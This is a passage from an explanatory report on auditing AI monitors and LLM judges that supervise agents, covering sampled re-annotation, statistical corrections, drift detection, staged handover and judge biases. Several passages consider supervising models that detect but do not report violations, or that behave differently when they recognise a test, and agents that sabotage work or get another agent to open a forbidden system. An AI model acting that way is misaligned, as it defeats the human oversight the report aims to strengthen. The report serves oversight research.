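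This kind of ranking helps, but a 20% error rate in the safer half is too high to leave unchecked. Ba and colleagues also warn that judges may agree for the same wrong reason, the shared blind spot that worries critics. A company that uses such a ranking should therefore keep sampling transcripts that look safe.

Suppose 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts look suspicious, and these contain 90 of the 99 misses. If reviewers read 1,000 from this group and 1,000 from the rest, and the company weights each group's results by the group's size, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is about 40 missed transcripts, compared with about 70 for a random sample of 2,000. But if all 99 misses are in the rest, the standard error rises to over 90. Targeted sampling is most useful once the company has some evidence about where its monitor fails.

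Another way to get enough bad transcripts is to make them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research organisation RAND that has a model edit an agent's transcript so that it breaks the rubric. On 16 such transcripts, three of the four judges tested each gave the right verdict 14 times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 11 times. Sixteen transcripts are too few to firmly separate the judges. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited transcripts before they were good enough to use. Planted violations let a company measure recall without reading thousands of harmless transcripts, but only for the kinds of violation that someone thought to plant.

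### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A company may also want to know how common violations are, or what share of a model's answers are correct. The AI supervisor's own count will be off if its errors lean in one direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. The method measures the AI's average error on the items people have labelled and subtracts it from the AI's average on the rest:

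corrected average = average AI label on the large set − average of (AI label − human label) on the small set

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the "rectifier". The monitor example uses the same correction. In the first month, the monitor flagged 1,000 transcripts. About 250 of those flags were wrong, and it missed about 99 bad transcripts, so its count was about 151 too high. Subtracting 151 from 1,000 gives an estimate of about 849 bad transcripts.

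The method is most useful where the quantity of interest isn't rare. Suppose a judge marks 72% of 100,000 answers correct. People label another 1,000 answers from the same source, and the judge marks 72% of these correct too. But it has passed 100 answers that people fail and failed 40 that people pass, so it is too generous by 60 in 1,000, or 6 percentage points. The corrected figure is 66%. A 95% range around it extends by:

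1.96 × √(variance of (AI label − human label) ÷ n + variance of AI labels ÷ N)

Here n is the number of items people labelled and N is the number in the large set. Because N is so large, the second term hardly matters, and the range is about 2.3 points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give 66%, but with a range of 2.9 points either way. Without the judge, the company would need about 1,600 human labels to reach the same precision.

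A later version of the method multiplies the AI labels by a number λ (lambda) in both parts of the calculation. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI labels are biased. A suitable λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. A poor AI judge therefore need not make the estimate less precise, though it won't save much human annotation.

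*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the AI labels account for. In the example, R² is about 0.46, so about 540 human labels combined with the judge's labels would be as informative as 1,000 human labels alone. If the judge's labels were unrelated to the human ones, R² would be zero and the company would still need all 1,000 human labels.

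The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. This fails if people labelled last month's answers and the company wants to correct this month's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore prefer an older correction that uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Both come from a sample that people have labelled:

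true share correct = (share the judge passes + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If half of the answers are correct, it rightly passes 45% of all answers and wrongly passes another 15%, so it reports an accuracy of 60%. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the true accuracy. Without the correction, this judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones, so weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

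Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling effort between correct and incorrect answers. People first label a small pilot sample, for example ten of each. The company then collects more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

This correction still works if the proportion of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how it can fail when they don't. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and measured how well AI judges told right answers from wrong ones, using the denominator of the formula above, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. For one judge, it was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a corrected comparison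 gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

A small denominator also magnifies any error in the numerator. If the denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten. With a judge that weak, the company should improve the judge or rely on human labels. When the company replaces the agent, it should have people label a sample of the new agent's transcripts, because the judge's old error rates may no longer apply.

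All these corrections apply to totals and averages. They can show that a monitor probably missed 99 bad transcripts, but they can't identify the 97 of them that nobody has read.

### Why disagreement rises

When reviewers start to disagree with a monitor more often, the company has to find out why before it changes anything. The monitor or the material may have changed, the reviewers may have become stricter or more careless, or someone may have rewritten the rubric.

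A monitor can change without the company deciding to change it, for instance when an outside supplier updates the model behind it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can move on the same answers because a different judge is grading them. They compared judges of increasing size in one model family and successive releases in another. Only one of these upgrades, from the smallest model to the next size up, brought a robust improvement. A company therefore can't assume that a newer judge will be better, or that its scores will be comparable with the old ones.

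To detect such a change, the company keeps a fixed reference set of transcripts whose labels people have already settled, and has the monitor relabel it regularly. The transcripts and the human labels stay the same, so if the monitor's labels change, the monitor has changed. Some models also give different answers to the same input between runs, so the company should run the set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. Dev and colleagues repeat identical inputs in their tests for this reason.

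A reference set can contain far more bad transcripts than ordinary use would supply, so it is a much more sensitive test of the monitor than a random sample. With 300 known bad transcripts, a fall in recall from 88% to 65% would raise the number of misses from about 35 one month to about 104 the next, too large an increase to attribute to chance. But the bad transcripts shouldn't all come from the monitor's own past flags, because the set would then contain only violations that the monitor has already caught.

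In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested how well a reference set can distinguish a change in the judge from a decline in the product it grades. Li replayed existing collections of chatbot answers and summaries as if the items were arriving one by one, and switched the judge from one Gemini model to another partway through. With 200 reference items, one regraded after every fifth new item, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items on chatbot answers. With 50 reference items, regraded a quarter as often, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

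Li also found that a common way of watching for drift, testing for a change after every new item, raised a false alarm on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed. Each test treats any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time as an alarm, so repeated testing creates many chances for a false one. Monthly checks reduce the problem, but twelve independent tests at the 5% level still have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

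Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake grows when the judge's scores on the reference set move away from their original relation to the human labels, and shrinks when they don't. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10%. The company can therefore check the stake as often as it likes without raising that chance. The results come from one author's simulations of shifts in average scores rather than rare violations, but the warning about repeated testing applies to any company that keeps checking its monitor.

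A monitor can also get worse without changing, because the cases it reads have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, simulated this with customer conversations from online shops. Updating the monitor's instructions with newly labelled examples could restore its performance, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The simulation supplied human labels immediately and for every item, which a company would not have in practice.

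New agents are one likely source of unfamiliar material. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on current models' answers struggled to judge newer models' answers but had relatively little trouble with older models' answers. A fixed reference set can't reveal this problem because it contains only old material. The company needs a fresh random sample each month, and it should compare miss rates across task types and agent versions. If most of the new misses come from one unfamiliar kind of work, the change in material probably caused them.

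The company checks the reviewers by mixing some old transcripts into their current work without telling them. If reviewers now fail transcripts that they passed in the spring under the same rubric, their standards have changed, and part of the monitor's apparent decline comes from that change. The repeats should include borderline cases, since a change in strictness will show there first. New reviewers should also grade the repeats, because the original reviewers may remember a striking transcript.

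Rubrics change for good reasons. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues found recurring problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural backgrounds. When a problem recurs, their experts revise the guidelines that both the human raters and the judge's instructions follow. If a company updates only the reviewers' copy, disagreement will jump even though the monitor and the agents haven't changed. Reviewers can measure the effect by labeling the same batch of transcripts under both the old and new rubrics.

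Each of these changes can increase disagreement in the fresh sample. The other two checks help to separate them:

| What changed | Monitor's labels on the reference set | Reviewers' labels on repeated transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Change | Stay the same |
| The material | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The reviewers | Stay the same | Change |
| The rubric, for reviewers only | Stay the same | Change, but not under the old rubric |
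| The rubric, for both | Change | Change, but not under the old rubric |

Suppose that in the second month of the earlier example, the monitor labels the reference set as it did before, and reviewers give the repeated transcripts the same labels as last time. According to the table, the likely cause is then a change in the material. If six of the eight misses also come from agents that have begun to work on databases, the company should add database cases to the rubric and the reference set. Replacing the monitor with a newer model might not help. Several causes can act at once, and with only eight misses, any explanation needs to be confirmed on more transcripts from the same kind of work.

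A company also has to decide how much disagreement should trigger an investigation. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each rater with the majority label. They raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This is fairer than a fixed threshold in weeks when the material is hard for everyone. But careless raters who often disagree with one another make an alert less likely, and a standard deviation calculated from as few as three raters is very uncertain. No alert occurred during the five-week test, so the response to one has not been tested in live use.

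### What re-annotation can't detect

Re-annotation catches a violation whether the monitor failed to detect it or detected it but didn't report it, because reviewers only need to see that a transcript the monitor passed breaks the rubric. This makes the method a fairly direct answer to the objection that an AI supervisor may be as untrustworthy as the systems it supervises, but only for faults that people can recognise.

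Lee and colleagues state that their method assumes human judgment is correct. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad transcripts that the monitor missed, the 2 they found in the first month imply about 198 misses instead of 99, and recall of 79% instead of 88%. If the agent's explanation misleads both the monitor and the reviewers, the monitor's mistake will count as a correct judgment. Reviewers can partly avoid this by checking network records or running the agent's code, as the investigating agent at OpenAI does, but that takes much longer than reading a transcript.

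Re-annotation can also miss a fault because the sample doesn't include it. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 10 of the 100,000 transcripts and the monitor passes all 10. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged transcripts has only about an 18% chance of containing at least one of them. Re-annotation works well for measuring common failures, but planted violations and targeted searches are more useful for finding a handful of serious ones.

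A monitor might recognise planted violations and reference sets as tests and label them more carefully than ordinary transcripts. Edited transcripts may contain small inconsistencies, and a reference set that the company uses every month may end up in a later model's training data. Random samples drawn after the monitor has recorded its verdicts largely avoid this problem, because nothing in a transcript shows whether a person will read it later. If the monitor catches far more planted violations than real ones of the same kind and difficulty, the company should suspect that it treats tests differently. Real violations are so rare, though, that collecting enough for this comparison may take many months of sampling.

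## Why people supervise first and when they can do less

When a company installs a new monitor, it doesn't yet have the months of sampling needed to know how often the monitor misses violations, and good results elsewhere are a poor guide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could stand in for a human labeller on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection, and the result depended mainly on the task. A judge that works well on customer chats may therefore do badly on agent transcripts.

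Agreement with an established model is the quickest substitute for a track record, but it is weak evidence that a monitor is accurate. When almost all transcripts are harmless, two monitors will agree on most of them by chance, and any further agreement could come from shared blind spots. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, call this "circular validation" and warn that it gives a false sense of accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how a chain of model judges can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment, for example by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. Both works argue from earlier research and don't measure how often this happens, but they suggest an inexpensive remedy, which is to compare the judge with people before trusting it.

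### People revise the rubric as they grade

A new supervisor also needs a rubric, and people can rarely finish one before seeing real output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem "criteria drift". They built a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs, writes automated checks for each, and keeps the checks that best match a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. They worked from a set of 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out and described well-known people and things mentioned in tweets.

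Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. One didn't want the model to list Nike if the tweet mentioned only "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only one person's grades.

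The study was small, and its participants had volunteered in response to a post about this problem. It can't show how common criteria drift is or how long it lasts. When the participants changed the proper-noun rule, they may simply have been lowering their standard to suit the model's habits. A company should therefore record the reason for each change to a rubric and have someone other than the grader approve it.

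*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) later found criteria drift in nutrition and maths teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria from a prompt alone, then revised them after reading a model's answers. Experts added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users in response to gaps. Five language models did the same exercise but didn't respond to errors or gaps in this way, which is a good reason not to let a model write the rubric alone. However, everyone's later criteria, including the experts', moved towards features already in the answers. Experts often thought of their criteria on first reading the prompt, so it makes sense to have them draft the rubric before they see any output.

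Even with fixed criteria, one round of human labels is an unreliable standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, usually about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, although the researchers gave originality, feasibility and other qualities much the same weight both times. They also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared after they adjusted for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. Those changes averaged 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so the study is better evidence that ratings are inconsistent than that standards shift steadily. Most violations are more clear-cut than the quality of a research idea, but borderline ones may not be.

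### Handing over in stages

A company can deal with these problems by handing over the work gradually. At first, people label everything, which requires a pilot with few enough agents for them to read every transcript. No workforce could have read the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitors analysed in August. The reviewers finish the rubric during the pilot, then relabel the early transcripts under the final version.

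The AI supervisor then labels the same transcripts, but people still make the decisions and can't see its labels. The company may adjust the supervisor's instructions at this stage, but it should test the result on transcripts it didn't use for the adjustment. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who build AI judges, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning and what the stopping criterion was. Anyone who keeps adjusting a judge will eventually get good figures, so the company should choose the pass mark in advance.

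*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one pass mark. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each person in turn and compares how well that person and the AI agree with the others, with a small allowance for the AI because it costs less. If the AI comes out ahead of at least half of the people, it can replace a human labeller.

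Omar and colleagues designed their version for projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the AI's, and the AI passes if disagreement within the group rises by no more than about 10%. Around 100 items are often enough. When the researchers tried several prompts for each model and kept the best, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95. Some of that gain may be luck, so a company that chooses prompts this way should retest the best one on new items.

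These tests suit judges better than monitors, because a random sample of 100 transcripts may contain one violation or none. To test a monitor, the company should add transcripts with known violations and set separate pass marks for precision and recall.

Once the supervisor passes, it starts making the decisions, and people re-annotate a sample. If the results stay good, the company can shrink the sample.

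### Rules borrowed from factories

Manufacturers have long had rules for when to inspect less. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, describes a plan that H. F. Dodge devised for goods on a conveyor belt. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are free of defects. They then check only a fraction of the items. If they find a defect, they go back to checking every item.

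For an AI supervisor, an "item" is a label and a "defect" is a label that reviewers overturn, so a bad transcript that the monitor correctly flags is not a defect. Factories have a close equivalent of re-annotation, which the standards body ASTM (2011) calls "checking inspection" and defines as sampling goods that a crew has already inspected in full, to find out how effective the crew is.

Suppose a monitor mislabels a share p of transcripts at random. Reviewers need i correct labels in a row before they switch to sampling a share f. By the standard formula for Dodge's plan, they will in the long run read:

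share people read = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

With a run of 500 and a 5% sample, reviewers read about 8% of transcripts if the monitor mislabels one in 1,000, and about 89% if it mislabels one in 100. A worse monitor automatically gets more human review. If reviewers correct every wrong label in the transcripts they read, no more than about 0.3% of all labels stay wrong, whatever the monitor's error rate.

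This protection takes a lot of work. For a company with 100,000 transcripts a month, reading 8% means reading 8,000 transcripts, which takes about 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. A single overturned label also brings back full review, even if the reviewer overturned it by mistake.

Rules for batches are less strict, because a batch can pass with a few defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) tightens inspection when quality falls and relaxes it after consistently good results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds in the table, apart from the option to skip batches, which ISO added in 2026.

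| Current inspection | When it becomes stricter | When it becomes lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | Inspectors stop accepting goods on the basis of samples after 5 failed batches | Normal after 5 passed batches in a row |
| Normal | Tightened when 2 batches fail out of 5 or fewer in a row | Reduced when a score for good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal after 1 failed batch | Inspectors may skip some batches if the producer qualifies |

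A batch could be one week's transcripts from one kind of work. It would fail if reviewers overturned more of the sampled labels than the company had agreed to allow. If five batches failed under tightened inspection, the company would take the monitor out of use and return the decisions to people. The exact numbers suit factories and may not suit monitors, but it is worth copying the rule that reduced inspection begins only after a long run of good batches and ends after one failure.

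A company should never reduce the sample to zero, because it would then have no way to find out that it needs to check more. Smaller samples also delay that discovery. If a monitor begins to mislabel one transcript in 100, a 5% sample will include its first mistake after about 2,000 transcripts on average, and a 1% sample after about 10,000.

### What should restore full review

A company that knows something has changed can return to full checking without waiting for mistakes to turn up in a sample. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, inspectors go back to checking every item if they find a defect, if production stops for more than three operating days, or if the product or the conditions of production change. For an AI supervisor, the corresponding events are a new model, a new kind of task, a changed rubric and a serious incident.

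In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) show that updating a model can change how it scores. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score proposals for machine-learning research. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% were different, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments could easily have missed the problem. The new Qwen model scored more leniently than the old one, and the new Gemma model may have been stricter.

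Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before using it. If its scores have bunched together, the company shouldn't use it. If the order of the items has changed, the company should rescore them, and if all the scores have moved by a similar amount, it can recalibrate. They chose their thresholds after seeing some of their data, though these also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models. A test this small would reveal a collapse like Mistral's, but could miss a modest fall in recall. A monitor that passes should therefore go back to labelling alongside people before it makes decisions again.

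A new kind of task calls for a new trial, even if the model stays the same. On 48 code-review items, the Mistral version that had failed on research proposals was more lenient than its predecessor but could still tell good work from bad, so a trial on code alone would have missed the failure on proposals.

When the rubric changes, the old record describes how well the supervisor applied a different standard. Small changes to the supervisor's instructions can matter too. Li gave the same Gemini judge a stricter prompt, and its scores for chatbot answers fell on four of five qualities, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and Yang reworded Mistral's instructions without changing their meaning, and the new version's scores regained some of their spread. Companies should treat an edited prompt as a changed supervisor, although rerunning the reference set may be enough to approve a minor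 edit.

After an incident, the company also has to recheck earlier transcripts. If inspectors working under *MIL-STD-1916* find a critical defect while sampling, they must check everything since the last good item. For transcripts, that stretch is too short, because a correct label on an unrelated transcript gives no information about the fault. Reviewers should instead search back to the last time the monitor caught a violation of the same kind. If they can't keep up with new transcripts in the meantime, the company can run fewer agents or restrict their tools until they catch up.

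### What a good record can't support

ISO intends its rules for a long series of batches from one producer using one process. By the same logic, a company needs a separate record for each combination of monitor, agent and type of work. If it pools them, months of good results on routine bug fixes could lead to lighter review of agents that manage servers. But developers replace their models so often that some separate records will never grow long enough to justify a small sample.

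Harmless transcripts also make up most of any good run. In the earlier example, about 850 of 100,000 transcripts were bad, so a run of 500 would contain about four. A monitor could complete the run by catching four obvious violations and passing everything else. Even a random sample of 2,000 would usually miss rare sabotage, and a run of 500 is even less likely to include it. The company would do better to count how many violations the monitor catches in a row, and to plant severe violations of kinds that rarely occur naturally.

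The 0.3% limit in Dodge's plan allows 300 wrong labels in 100,000 transcripts, which would be tolerable for minor rule-breaking but not for sabotage. A person should still approve any irreversible action by an agent, such as deleting a company's backups, however good the monitor's record is.

The comparison with factories also fails if the supervising model doesn't report problems it detects. Inspection doesn't change factory goods, but a model may label transcripts differently if it can tell a trial from real use. Testing the model while its labels have no effect can't rule this out. Keeping the instructions and transcript format identical when the model takes over makes the trial and real use harder to tell apart, and comparing miss rates before and after may expose a difference.

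### When people are the weaker check

Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, thinks relying on human reviewers is already a mistake. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), he argues that AI systems act too fast for people to supervise, and that human review at best explains failures after the damage is done. He doesn't consider sampled audits real oversight either. He wants independent AI systems to do the monitoring, while people set the rules and thresholds and remain accountable for the results.

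Kazim's company stands to benefit from this arrangement, but he is right that a weekly sample can't stop a harmful action. The monitor is supposed to do that, and people read the sample to find out whether it does. Kazim's proposal still needs some way to check this.

The research itself contains better evidence against human labels. In Shankar and colleagues' study, five of the nine participants doubted their own grades on some criteria, such as whether an answer stayed within a word limit, which a short program can check perfectly. Omar and colleagues found that in many of the cases where a model passed their test, replacing one of the people with the model increased agreement among the labels. The model then matched the group's shared view better than a typical member did.

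If a program can settle the matter, the company should use it and have people decide what it checks. Many rubrics can't be checked this way. Whether an agent went beyond what its user wanted, for example, depends on what people count as going too far. Omar and colleagues point out that human judgment defines the correct label in such cases. An AI may apply that standard more consistently than any one person, but the company still needs human labels to know what the standard is. Kazim leaves the rules and thresholds to people, and the studies of criteria drift suggest that people will set these badly if they never grade real output.

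However, human agreement doesn't show that a standard is good. Thomas and colleagues give the example of annotators who define student engagement as raising hands. They could agree perfectly and still miss every quiet but engaged student, and an AI trained on their labels would miss the same students. Similarly, if a rubric defines rule-breaking as opening a forbidden system, both the reviewers and the monitor could pass an agent that gets another agent to open it.

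## Controlled experiments on AI judges

An AI judge may respond to features that aren't in its rubric, such as which of two answers comes first. Researchers can test for this by changing one such feature, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the test can reveal errors without human labels.

### The order of answers

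Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a judge may favour an answer because of its position, and newer models still do this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested thirteen models on 650 questions with six answers each. The models compared every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality. The table shows how often the second verdict differed from the first.

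| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students' figures come from only 50 questions, and different students judged the two orders. The figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people, and they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better judge than a person. The hard set matters more for training, where a judge often has to choose among several similar answers from one model.

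Some of these inconsistencies may be random, because a model can give different verdicts on identical input. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how to tell when chance can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a judge picks the answer it rates higher with probability p each time, whatever the order. Its verdicts on the two orders then conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the verdicts conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%.

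Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of openly available models (each a set of related models from one developer) compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The two verdicts conflicted on 55.4% of pairs. Random variation alone would be expected to produce conflicts on at most 50%. Gemma 2's rate was 78.8%, far above that limit and about what one would expect from a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time. Yi 1.5 was slightly above the limit at 53.4%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were below it, so their conflicts could be random or come from a milder order bias.

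The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels any advantage from position, but with a judge like Gemma 2 it turns almost four pairs in five into ties. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time has no second answer to swap, so position bias mainly affects judges that compare answers.

Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers. On the hard set, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Conflicting pairs, which each require at least one change, account for about 3.8 and 6.5 of these changes. The judges therefore added few circular contradictions, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

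Having the judge write a rubric once for each question, then apply it to every pair, reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. Across the thirteen models, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors on benchmarks with known answers (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89), so checking consistency is an easy way to reject a bad judge. It can't establish that a judge is good, because one that always chose the longer answer would pass all of these tests.

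### Length, formatting and citations

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that favours them isn't necessarily biased. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to change an answer's length without changing its content. The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues released in March 2026, automates this. It also paraphrases answers, changes their spacing and indentation, and rewrites some to reverse the correct verdict.

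Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on ten items from each of three collections. One collection consisted of essays, which the models scored from 1 to 6. For the other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, the models mainly gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply was harmful or helped with misuse. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

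| Change to the item | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, item repeated | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Made longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Made shorter | 48% | not tested | 73% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disrupt judges more than wording changes do, except on FORTRESS. The first row weakens that conclusion. The judges matched the expected score on only 38% of unaltered essays, so layout changes can't explain most of their failures there. Layout changes may have done some harm on HarmBench, but with only ten items, one verdict moves a judge's result by about ten percentage points. Dev and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

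The last row is more worrying for supervision. When an edit reversed the correct verdict, the judges gave the new correct verdict only 50% to 63% of the time. Some edits may have been too subtle or may not have worked, although another model checked them and human reviewers accepted them.

Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found a length bias in three of them but not in the fourth, Skywork. The paper warns that a judge's overall accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences.

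Citations pose a similar problem, because a reference makes a claim look well supported even if the source doesn't exist. A company could test for this by adding invented references to answers it knows are wrong, without changing anything else. If the judge then passes more of them, it is rewarding the appearance of evidence. This test is especially useful for a judge that grades research reports, since a model trained on its scores could learn to invent sources.

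### Favouritism towards related models

When a judge votes for its own answer, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. The win rates that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but two studies from 2026 were designed to separate them. Awuni and colleagues gave the same answers to different judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the judge the same and changed who had written the answer.

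In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges graded answers from their own model family but never their own answers. A win counted as 100 points and a tie as 50. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 62 points and other families' answers 46, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge scored Yi's answers slightly lower than the rest, so it appeared unbiased. But unrelated judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the scores that related and unrelated judges gave the same answers.

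| Family | Score from related judge | Score from unrelated judges | Bias | Apparent bias before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

(The Llama bias is calculated from unrounded scores.) After the correction, all four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points (95% range 5.3 to 8.4). Qwen and Yi had the same bias, although their uncorrected figures were the furthest apart of the four.

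To check this result, the researchers had two people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The two agreed on 266. Taking their verdicts into account didn't reduce the bias, and neither did running smaller judges at full numerical precision, which gave an average bias of 6.6 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge nearly halved the bias, to 3.7 points, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

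Predictability may explain much of the judges' bias toward text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, because something else could make the text both predictable and likely to be rated highly. But if predictability is the cause, a judge can favour its own family's text without identifying where it came from.

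A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be bad at grading answers to it, and will then choose wrong answers whoever wrote them. Earlier studies had counted some of these errors as favouritism, a problem that Roytburg and colleagues address.

To separate the two, the researchers took questions the judge had got wrong and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

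They used this method to rerun experiments from four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B compared its own wrong maths answers with correct ones, it gave its own an average 33% probability of being better. It gave other models' wrong answers nearly 38%, so it did not favour its own.

One earlier study, from 2024, linked models' preference for their own news summaries to an ability to recognise them. In the rerun, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 percentage points. The size of this reversal is uncertain because GPT-5, rather than a person, decided which summaries were inferior, but the result does not support the idea that these judges favoured their own work.

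The results for individual models are less reassuring than the average. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the remaining self-preference rose steadily with the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion weights to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B showed 23.3 points. The last two figures rest on only 50 and 58 questions, because these larger models got few questions wrong, but Qwen's self-preference also rose with size on a test of general helpfulness. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned this way.

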